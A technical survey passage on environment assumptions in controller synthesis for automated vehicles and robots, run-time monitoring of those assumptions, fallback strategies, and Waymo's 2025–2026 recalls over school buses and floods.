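Seshia solves a simplified version of the problem with an algorithm from *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, a 2014 paper by Li, Sadigh and colleagues. They wanted a car that drives itself most of the time but hands over to a human driver early enough when it might fail. The specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees" and is written in temporal logic, which has operators for "at every moment" (G), "at the next moment" (X) and "eventually" (F). Its parts must fit a restricted pattern called GR(1),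 which allows a controller to be built in time polynomial in the number of states. With unrestricted temporal logic, this can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Treat control as a game. In each turn the environment chooses the inputs, such as where the other cars go, and then the system chooses its outputs. If the system can meet its guarantees whatever the environment does, the specification is realizable. The winning strategy is the controller, and it needs no further assumptions.
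2. If the system can't always win, compute a winning strategy for the environment, called a counterstrategy. Draw it as a graph, with situations as nodes and moves as arrows.
3. Mark the failures. Some are dead ends, where the system has no legal move left. Others are loops in which the environment can keep the system from its goal for ever. Merge each loop into a single node.
4. Remove every node that is fewer than T steps from a failure, where T is the warning time the driver needs.
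5. Give each remaining arrow a cost, and find the cheapest set of arrows whose removal cuts the starting positions off from the failures. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem with fast solutions.
6. Turn each arrow in the cut into a rule of the form G(a → ¬X b), meaning that in situation a the environment does not do b next. Add these rules to the assumptions, build the controller, and build a monitor that alerts the driver when the environment breaks a rule.

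The cost in step 5 balances two concerns. A move made far from any failure is less likely to lead to one, but an alert at that point leaves the human in charge for longer. Li, Sadigh and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds for T. If each step of the game lasted half a second, T would be between 2 and 5.

Their main example is a car, A, that has to keep another car, B, in view. The road has two lanes of five cells, one numbered 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the other 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. A can see two cells ahead unless something is in the way. In each step, A and a third car, C, can move up to two cells forward, and B can move one. If C reaches cell 5 when B is in cell 8 and A is in cell 4 or 6, C blocks the view and A loses B. With T = 1, the algorithm produces one assumption with three parts. When A is in cell 4, B in cell 6 and C in cell 1, the next step must not be any of these:

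| B's next cell | C's next cell |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 |

A monitor can check this almost instantly, and it warns the driver at least one step before A can lose sight of B. But the assumption excludes a lot of ordinary driving. If B and C stay in their lanes, they have six possible joint moves from this position, and the table rules out three. C would break the assumption just by moving forward one cell while B waited. The algorithm rules this out because a hostile driver in C's position could then block the view, although most drivers have no such plan. Worst-case models of traffic cause false alarms for the same reason.

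*Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (2026) assumes a less hostile opponent. The environment has to follow one of several known patterns, and the system must win whichever pattern it follows. This should give fewer false alarms if real drivers fit one of the patterns.

### From ten cells to a real road

Three cars can occupy ten cells in 720 ways, and ten cars can occupy a thousand cells in about 10³⁰ ways. The algorithm builds its graph explicitly, so it can't handle a road that size. Seshia lists this first among its limitations. He also notes that the algorithm works only where dividing the road into cells makes sense for planning. Sideways speed is continuous, so it could not have produced the limits of 1 and 0.5 metres per second in his own lane-change example.

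Symbolic methods avoid the grid by calculating with formulas. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) treats one car following another as a game in continuous space, in which the lead car may accelerate and brake freely within physical limits. In the computed solution, the following car can always avoid a collision if it is behind the lead car and no faster. An engineer can read and check that condition quickly, but it is stricter than necessary. If both cars brake at 8 m/s² and there is no response time, the formula for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets a car at 21 metres per second follow one at 20 with a gap of only 2.6 metres. The example also includes only two cars in one lane.

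### Why there may be no weakest assumption

The idea of computing assumptions is older than Seshia's proposal. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) started from hardware specifications that turned out to be unrealizable. In a simplified version of one, a circuit must eventually grant every request, but must not give a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal or another grant. The environment can send "cancel" forever, and then the circuit can never grant anything.

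One repair is to assume that "cancel" never comes, but the resulting circuit could ignore the signal altogether. It is enough to assume that every request is followed, at some later step, by a moment without "cancel". A still weaker assumption no longer requires this once the circuit has granted the request, and another no longer requires it once the circuit has broken its own rule. Each version permits more behaviour than the one before but is harder to read, and there are infinitely many others in between.

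Sometimes no single weakest assumption exists. Suppose a robot has to choose either the front or back door and wait there for a visitor. Assuming that somebody will come to the front door is enough for the robot to succeed, and so is assuming that somebody will come to the back. The weaker assumption that somebody will come to one door or the other isn't enough, because the robot has to choose before it knows which. Chatterjee and colleagues give a formula with this structure. In such cases, whoever uses the method has to decide which assumption is more plausible, which requires knowledge of the real environment.

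The search has two parts. The first forbids every environment move after which the specification couldn't be satisfied even if the system and the environment cooperated. There is exactly one smallest set of such moves, and a program can find it in polynomial time. The second adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves again and again if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of these conditions is NP-hard, so in practice a program looks for a set from which it can't remove any condition without making the assumptions too weak.

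Li, Dworkin and Seshia introduced the use of counterstrategies in 2011, and Alur, Moarref and Topcu developed it further in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. Later work tried to make the sets of added assumptions smaller and more relevant. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) directs the new assumptions at the part of the specification that causes the conflict. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) search for the smallest sufficient set of added assumptions.

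An assumption should be small because somebody has to judge whether it is true of the real world. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) requires assumptions to be simple enough for the user to understand and evaluate. An engineer could compare "B drifts sideways at less than 0.5 metres per second" with traffic recordings. A thousand rules about cell numbers might permit more behaviour, but nobody could tell whether they were reasonable, so a slightly stronger assumption that people can check is usually better for a safety argument.

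### How far the model should extend

An assumption can refer only to things in the model, so designers also need to know whether the model covers enough. Damm and Finkbeiner proposed a test for this in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (2011). They call the set of phenomena in a model its perimeter.

In one example, a driver-assistance system should keep the car safe and, as a lower priority, avoid braking. It receives a warning when there is an obstacle ahead. A simple model of the environment has no lanes, so if the car doesn't brake after a warning, it may or may not crash. The system could never brake, brake only after a warning, or always brake. Always braking is worse than braking only after a warning. But the model gives no way to choose between never braking and braking only after a warning, because the first might lead to a crash and the second might make the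 car brake unnecessarily.

In a larger model with two lanes, the warning comes only when the obstacle is in the car's own lane. Braking after a warning is now at least as good as the other two strategies in every case. Damm and Finkbeiner call this remorsefree dominance, meaning that whatever disturbances occur, the driver never has reason to wish afterwards for another strategy. Braking after a warning still can't guarantee safety, since a burst tyre can make all three strategies fail. They call a model optimal if it has a strategy that would stay dominant no matter how much detail anyone added, and they give an algorithm that checks whether a model is optimal.

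The idea is attractive because it gives designers a reason to stop adding detail. They could leave out the colour of a parked van, because including it wouldn't change which strategy is best. However, the test works only if the simple model already permits everything a more detailed one would, so it can find where a model is vague but not where it is wrong. If the designers forgot burst tyres and wrote that braking always works, the model with lanes would still pass.

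A component also needs weaker assumptions about its environment to have a dominant strategy than to have one that always wins. *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* (2016) computes the assumptions needed for a dominant strategy.

### Controllers that win by breaking their assumptions

A specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller can satisfy it by making them false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player on the team gets injured, and who can keep the promise without winning by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

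Their technical example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. The specification assumes that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one without a grant, and both break an assumption. Similarly, a car whose guarantee assumed that nobody would cut in could satisfy its specification by leaving such a large gap that somebody soon did.

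The GR(1) method partly guards against a controller that never grants, by requiring the controller to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. But if the specification allows the grant to come "eventually" instead of in the next step, the method no longer rules out this controller, because there is no step by which the grant must come.

A stronger defence is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. Chatterjee and colleagues required this in 2008, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes it in its definition of an environment assumption. A program can check whether an assumption meets this condition by swapping the roles of the system and the environment, although for unrestricted temporal logic this is as hard as building a controller. Bloem and colleagues consider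 the condition rather strong.

Li, Sadigh and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a small specification that shows why such a check is necessary. An output y may be on only when an input x is on, and y must come on again and again. The specification already assumes that x goes off again and again, but it is unrealizable because the environment can leave x off for good. The algorithm adds rules under which x is on at every step after the first. This makes the specification realizable, but x can no longer keep going off as the original assumption requires. No environment can therefore satisfy all the assumptions while the controller obeys its rule about y, so the guarantee never applies.

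The controller needs x to come on again and again. The algorithm can't produce this as an assumption, because its rules cover only pairs of consecutive steps. The rules are limited in this way so that the assumptions can be monitored. No finite record can show that x will never come on again, so a monitor could never report that this assumption had failed.

Controllers can also misbehave when the assumptions fail for other reasons. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification no longer requires anything of the system, so it may stop serving any planes at all. They describe a remedy by Ehlers and Topcu, whose controllers tolerate up to k violations of the assumptions in a row if a long enough period without violations follows.

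### Auditing the finished controller

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) implemented some of these checks in software for building robot controllers. Before building a controller, the software can replace the system's goal with an impossible one and play the game again. If the system still wins, it must be able to force the environment to violate the assumptions, and the software reports which assumptions are responsible. After building the controller, the software searches its states for dead ends, breaches of the rules for starting and finishing actions, and traps from which the robot can't reach its goal. If it finds any of these, it does not produce the executable program.

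They tested the software in six comparisons, using a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a small drone. Robots often fail at an action and try again, and the comparisons covered several ways of writing this into the specification. Only one of these ways produced working controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings they tried for the robot's actions. With another, a controller could be realizable and still get stuck in a cycle that kept it from ever reaching its goal.

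All these variants were reasonable attempts to express the same intention, and the realizability check alone did not distinguish the good ones from the bad, so the result is well worth auditing. The controllers are small. One for the river-crossing puzzle had 37 states, which a program can search completely.

### Repairing a specification after an assumption fails

When the environment breaks an assumption during operation, engineers can weaken the assumption to match the behavior they observed. The difficulty is doing this without giving up more guarantees than necessary.

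*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter guarantees that each request eventually receives access, that the two devices never have access at once, and that neither has access while the connection is locked. It assumes that nobody ever locks the connection, but in the example somebody does.

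An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the guarantee about locking, so the new arbiter ignored the lock. Georgescu and colleagues point out two repairs that keep every guarantee. One assumes that the connection is locked only when neither device has access, and the other assumes that a locked connection is always eventually unlocked.

The second repair is sound because the arbiter can wait for the lock to open and then grant access, although no monitor could ever detect that the repair's assumption had failed. The first repair has the same flaw as the coach's promise. Its assumption, that the connection is locked only when neither device has access, is logically identical to the guarantee that neither device has access while the connection is locked. If the connection stays locked, the arbiter can answer a request only by granting access anyway, which breaks both the assumption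 and the guarantee.

Georgescu and colleagues' method learns weaker formulas from the observed failure and compares many possible repairs. In all five case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee. This is much better than deleting guarantees, but the arbiter example shows that counting the guarantees kept is not enough. Each repaired specification must also be checked for controllers that can break its assumptions.

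Another approach keeps the task and gives the robot new abilities. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that carries a cup between two tables and must not take an empty cup into a certain area. The specification includes the assumption that the cup can become empty only on a table. If the cup becomes empty on the way, the robot needs a new movement that takes it back. A language model proposes new movements, and a formal check tests whether the specification is realizable with them and without the broken assumption. If it isn't, the program describes the problem in plain English and the language model tries again, up to five times.

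They tested this on 12 broken assumptions in four simulated workplaces, with three runs each:

| Version | Successful repairs (of 36 runs) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 35 |
| No feedback after failed attempts | 26 |
| No translation of the problem into plain English | 20 |

In the smallest workplace, the full system took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for an earlier method that used only formal techniques. In the three larger workplaces, which had 64 to 79 variables, the earlier method never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. Without a time limit, it ran out of memory on one case after more than five hours.

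This division of labour is sensible because a wrong suggestion from the language model only wastes time. It also eases the problem of scale, since the program only has to check a repair instead of searching for one. But the check covers only the discrete model of the workplace, so it can't show that the robot's arm will carry out the new movement as described. The method is also too slow for some uses. A robot holding a cup can wait a minute and a half for new instructions, but a car in traffic needs a fallback that is ready before the assumption fails.

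## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A limit on how fast a neighbouring car may drift sideways protects nobody unless the automated car can tell when its neighbour exceeds it. That is the job of a run-time monitor. If an assumption fails, the monitor raises an alarm and the system can switch to a fallback. Monitors differ in what they check:

| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
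|---|---|---|---|
| Logical monitor | Sensor readings, the system's own state and outputs | Whether a stated assumption holds | Anything that no assumption mentions |
| ODD monitor | Position, weather, light, road type | Whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions it doesn't measure, or measures wrongly |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Camera images, or a network's internal response to them | A score for how unusual the input is | Strange things that resemble familiar ones, and mistakes on familiar inputs |

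### One expression for the proof and the monitor

A logical monitor can take very little computation, as with Seshia's lane-change assumption. But engineers often write the monitor separately from the proof, so their assumptions may differ slightly. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues avoid this in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018) by generating both the monitor and the proof from a single formal expression.

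One example is a cruise control with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at its speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. When any combination of inputs could occur, the proof covered 949 states and took about 20 minutes. Under the assumptions that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the proof covered 355 states and took less than five minutes.

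Next they changed the program so that the car could not override its driver. They could prove this version correct only under the assumption about the driver, and in a simulated motorway they made the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged the violation when it happened. Developers can learn from the log which assumption to revise, but a driver on a real motorway would get no warning. The monitor also depends on the input "safe", so it logs nothing if the sensors wrongly report that it is safe to accelerate.

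### Recognising the edge of the ODD

An ODD may mention road markings, surface damage and roadworks. Training a separate detector for each would take a great deal of work, but a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, might recognise many of them without special training.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right condition in 73 per cent of the photographs, GPT-4o in 72, Llama 4 Maverick in 67 and Molmo in 45. The instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o was right in only 40 per cent when it received the conditions as one long list, and did best with five specialised prompts that told it how to reason step by step.

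The researchers consider 73 per cent too low for a monitor in a car, but good enough to help people check routes in advance. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than driving, because the researchers chose photographs that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight. They also couldn't count false alarms, since each photograph had only one label even if it showed several conditions. On a second set of street photographs with broader categories, Gemini found 97.7 per cent of the labelled items, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. In a car, a wrong report could cause a needless stop in dense traffic.

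An average over 232 conditions can also hide a weakness in an important one. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of automated lorries that drive between freight hubs. To argue that a lorry is safe when it leaves its ODD, the manufacturer has to show that the lorry classifies the conditions correctly, recognises that they are outside the limits, and carries out the right manoeuvre. One suggested measure after release is how often the lorries fail to detect snowfall. To calculate this, the manufacturer would need a separate record of when it snowed, such as weather station data.

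A monitor can also miss failures because it leaves out a condition that matters, even if it measures the others perfectly. Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulations to train a monitor for TaxiNet, the network that steers aircraft by camera. The monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position to predict whether the aircraft would soon stray from the centre line. Most of its alarms came on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors. But it missed aircraft straying about 1,000 feet along the runway, where black skid marks covered the line, because none of its inputs changed there. When the researchers added skid marks as an input, the monitor learned to raise an alarm after ten time steps over them, and a backup controller steered the aircraft back to the line. A real aircraft would need a map of the skid marks or a sensor to detect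 them, preferably one other than the camera TaxiNet uses.

### A confidence score in place of yes or no

Some monitors output a degree of confidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for the pedestrian detector of a car that parks itself. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, poor light, a wet surface and speed.
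2. Turn this tree of causes into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.
3. Add the quality of the training data and the detector's own uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, run the detector several times with random parts of it switched off, and measure how much its answers vary.
4. While the car is moving, enter the current weather, road type and speed, and calculate the probability that the detector is reliable enough.

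Including the weather makes sense because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output in fog. However, experts initially supply the probabilities, and the driving-simulator demonstration includes no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether the score falls when the detector is about to fail. The limits learned from simulated drives also need checking. In some conditions at 60 km/h without rain, the car is inside its ODD under one published rule but outside it under another.

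### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch things that nobody listed. Many use the neural network that is already in the car. One common method raises an alarm if the network's internal features for a new image are far from those for its training images. Another raises an alarm if the network scores no possible answer clearly above the others.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A network learns features that separate its training classes from each other, and these features may not separate those classes from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance method scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that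 a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The method based on uncertainty also fails when a familiar image is ambiguous, because the network is then uncertain even though the image is not new. Larger models and training on examples of strange images did not remove these problems. In a car, a network trained to recognise vehicles and pedestrians may therefore have no features that distinguish a fire hose from a painted line.

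*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in some settings, and identifies others where one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Engineers cannot tell from either result whether a detector will flag the next unfamiliar object on a particular street.

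Combining monitors helps, at a price. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with its ODD. Another compared properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training pictures. The last compared the network's internal values with values recorded when it had been right. The network made mistakes on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test pictures. These percentages follow from the published results:

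| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Mistakes caught | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Picture properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The checks on ODD limits and picture properties were hardly better than chance at finding mistakes, since someone who rejected pictures at random would be right 20.2 per cent of the time. This is partly because the checks are meant to reject conditions the network was not built for, even if it copes with them. On pictures the researchers had deliberately degraded, the check on picture properties often did much better. It rejected every picture with the heaviest noise, and the network was wrong on 82 per cent of those. But with a medium blur like frosted glass, it caught fewer than one in six mistakes. Dario and colleagues conclude that such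 monitors still reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

### When 99 alarms in 100 are false

Even an excellent monitor gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks. A million checks would produce these results:

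| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption has failed (100 checks) | 99 | 1 |
| Assumption holds (999,900 checks) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, if p is the share of checks in which the assumption fails, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(failure | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If this monitor checked once a second, it would give a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half its alarms to be right.

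Whether these false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. Slowing down slightly 101 times needlessly for each real failure might be acceptable, but stopping on a motorway that often would not be. Stopping at every alarm reduces the total harm only if ignoring a real failure is more than 101 times as harmful as a needless stop. People also start to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong, which is why Torfah and colleagues advise against designing one that never misses a failure regardless of how many false alarms it raises.

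### Checking again

An obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the failure lasts and the monitor's errors are independent, this works extremely well:

| Alarms required in a row | Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Waiting for a third alarm means missing a few more violated assumptions and responding later to the rest. With checks half a second apart, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between the first alarm and the third.

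Repeated checks help little if the false alarms have a lasting cause. Suppose half of them are random and the other half come from something harmless that stays in view, such as steam from a drain. Requiring three alarms in a row removes nearly all the random ones but none of those caused by steam. About 1 in 50 of the remaining alarms is then correct, and further checks don't improve that. Repeated checks also don't help with a failure that the monitor never detects, or one that ends before the third check.

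Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much a monitor improves when it uses several frames instead of one. Their monitor examines the internal values of a neural network that detects road users with a laser sensor. The network missed at least one road user in a strip of road ahead in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15 per cent. When set to catch 95 per cent of those frames, a monitor that used single frames gave false alarms on 82 per cent of the frames without a miss. Using four frames covering 1.5 seconds reduced this to 76 per cent.

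When the better version gives an alarm, the chance that the network has missed a road user therefore rises only from 15 to 18 per cent. If the network missed someone in just 1 frame in 10,000, and the monitor's rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 8,000 would be correct. Extra frames help only a little, as one would expect if the network's misses persist from one frame to the next. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using their monitor as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm on its own.

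### Handing over to a simpler controller

When the monitor raises an alarm, something has to take control. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A decision module, which contains the monitor, switches between them. This arrangement resembles Koopman's doer and checker.

The module must switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s², so a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. If the brakes can take half a second to respond after the danger appears in the readings, the car can travel another 10 metres in that time. The module therefore has to switch when a stationary obstacle is 60 metres away.

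Switching back also needs a margin. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that a vehicle may keep crossing an ODD limit if conditions hover around it. If the humidity limit were 90 per cent, the vehicle could leave normal driving at 90 and return only below 85.

The simple controller's proof also depends on assumptions. The 50-metre figure holds only if the road has enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² and the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. If a camera problem triggered the alarm and the simple controller uses the same camera, switching achieves little. In the TaxiNet experiment, the backup was a program that imitated a human pilot, so the results show that the monitor switched at useful moments, but not that a real backup would have coped.

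### Slowing down or calling a person

Instead of stopping, a vehicle can sometimes continue in a degraded mode with tighter limits. Suppose a car can brake at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay, and it normally detects obstacles at 70 metres, which is enough distance to stop from 20 metres per second. If a sensor fault halves that range to 35 metres, the car can continue at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h). This is safe only if the software has measured the remaining range correctly.

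Handing over to a person takes time. The reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds used to compute assumptions suit a driver who is already watching the road. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to understand the situation and take the wheel, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres before the driver has control. If the car first detects roadworks at 100 metres, it has only five seconds, so it must either slow down before handing over or get earlier notice, perhaps from a map. Monitors that predict failures don't yet give enough warning. Yatbaz and colleagues' predictions 1.5 seconds ahead were almost as good as their judgement of the current frame, but they got worse at 2.5 seconds.

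A remote operator has the same problem and also needs a working connection. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks an operator to guide it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the automated driving system isn't designed for construction sites, so the car has no reliable way to stop safely.

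One proposal is to allow remote driving only where the vehicle can stop safely without a connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. The rule is sensible, but so far it has been illustrated only with an example. It also makes remote operators less useful, because the vehicle must be able to stop safely wherever it requests remote help.

### Stopping on a railway crossing

The last resort is usually a minimal risk condition, which J3016, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the vehicle there. The remaining risk is not necessarily small. An earlier simulation study by several of the same researchers found that simply braking in a straight line on an urban road can be unsafe when another vehicle is following.

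Every fallback depends on its own environment assumptions:

| Fallback | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Drivers behind have room to stop, and the lane is a safe place to stand |
| Pull over | There is a free space at the roadside, and the vehicle can detect it |
| Continue slowly | The remaining sensors work as well as the software estimates |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is awake and has enough time |
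| Hand over to a remote operator | An operator is free and the connection holds |

The assumption that a car can safely brake to a stop in its lane is false on a railway crossing. Suppose the tracks and the space a train needs take up 10 metres of road, and a car 5 metres long has just driven onto them when an alarm sounds. The car must travel 15 metres to get clear, which takes three seconds at 5 metres per second. During that time, it may have to rely on the component that caused the alarm.

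The best protection is to act before the car reaches the tracks. The car should enter the crossing only if there is at least a car's length of free road on the other side, and a monitor should check the car's sensors beforehand. The fallback also depends on the locations of the crossings, so even a rule as simple as "stop if in doubt" requires a map or a crossing detector.

A vehicle may also leave its ODD without triggering an alarm. It then keeps driving normally, and if something else fails, it has to attempt a fallback that nobody has shown it can carry out in those conditions.

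### Violations that leave no trace

Some violations are impossible for any monitor to catch because the readings are identical whether or not the assumption holds. A monitor's output depends only on the readings, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases, and its detection rate for that failure equals its false-alarm rate.

A monitor that cannot tell whether a parked van hides a child can only raise an alarm at every van or at none. The first TaxiNet monitor had this problem at the skid marks, where its inputs were the same as on clean runway. Adding a new input helped, whereas more training data or computing power would not have.

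Other violations, such as lost grip on wet leaves, leave a trace only when it is too late.

Designers can sometimes add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases, such as a roadside camera with a view behind the van. They can also keep the car off streets where the assumption is doubtful. Or they can make the assumption unnecessary by having the car pass every parked van slowly enough to stop for a child. The car then doesn't need to detect whether a child is there, but every trip is slower, even when there is no child.

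## Waymo's recalls over floods, closed freeways and traffic control

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Designers of automated cars know that a parked vehicle can hide a child, so not everyone had overlooked this hazard.

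Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has had to correct how its cars respond to several other conditions. Its recalls are the best record of these corrections. Five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concern school buses, floods, closed freeways and officers directing traffic. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect, with a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software itself, so they don't need to return to a workshop.

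The fix for each failure depends on where it began. If nobody specified the condition, the specification needs a new entry. If the car had rules for the condition but failed to recognise it, it needs better perception. If it recognised the condition but responded wrongly, it needs a better rule.

Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) for California, set out in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), includes every type of road, every speed limit and all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. Floods and roadworks were therefore inside the ODD, but such a broad permission doesn't show that anyone had decided how the car should respond to them. The letter also lets Waymo tighten its operating limits at any time, and Waymo did so repeatedly in 2026.

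### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

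These cars recognised the bus but misjudged its driver's intentions, responding as if a bus with its stop arm out were waiting for traffic to clear. The feature responsible had been harmless until an update to a different part of the software.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

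The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

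The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, compared with almost a year between then and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 15 in the next 50, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. Still, the later incidents show either that the update didn't fully remove the fault Waymo had found or that there was another cause. The recall filing can't be used to tell which, because Waymo submitted it in December 2025.

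Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case.

### Flood water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed.

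This is the clearest case of a car that detected a condition but responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but a car has to stop if it can't cross the water.

Waymo says the defect affects only "higher speed roadways" but doesn't explain why. The designers may have made the car less likely to stop on fast roads because stopping there risks a collision from behind. If so, the car was following a reasonable rule about traffic when the water was the greater danger.

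The filing also doesn't give the car's estimate of the probability that the water was too deep. Cameras and laser sensors mostly detect the surface of muddy water, not the road underneath, so the car may have been unable to measure the depth. If so, it would have needed a rule for water that might be too deep, and driving on amounted to assuming that the water was shallow enough.

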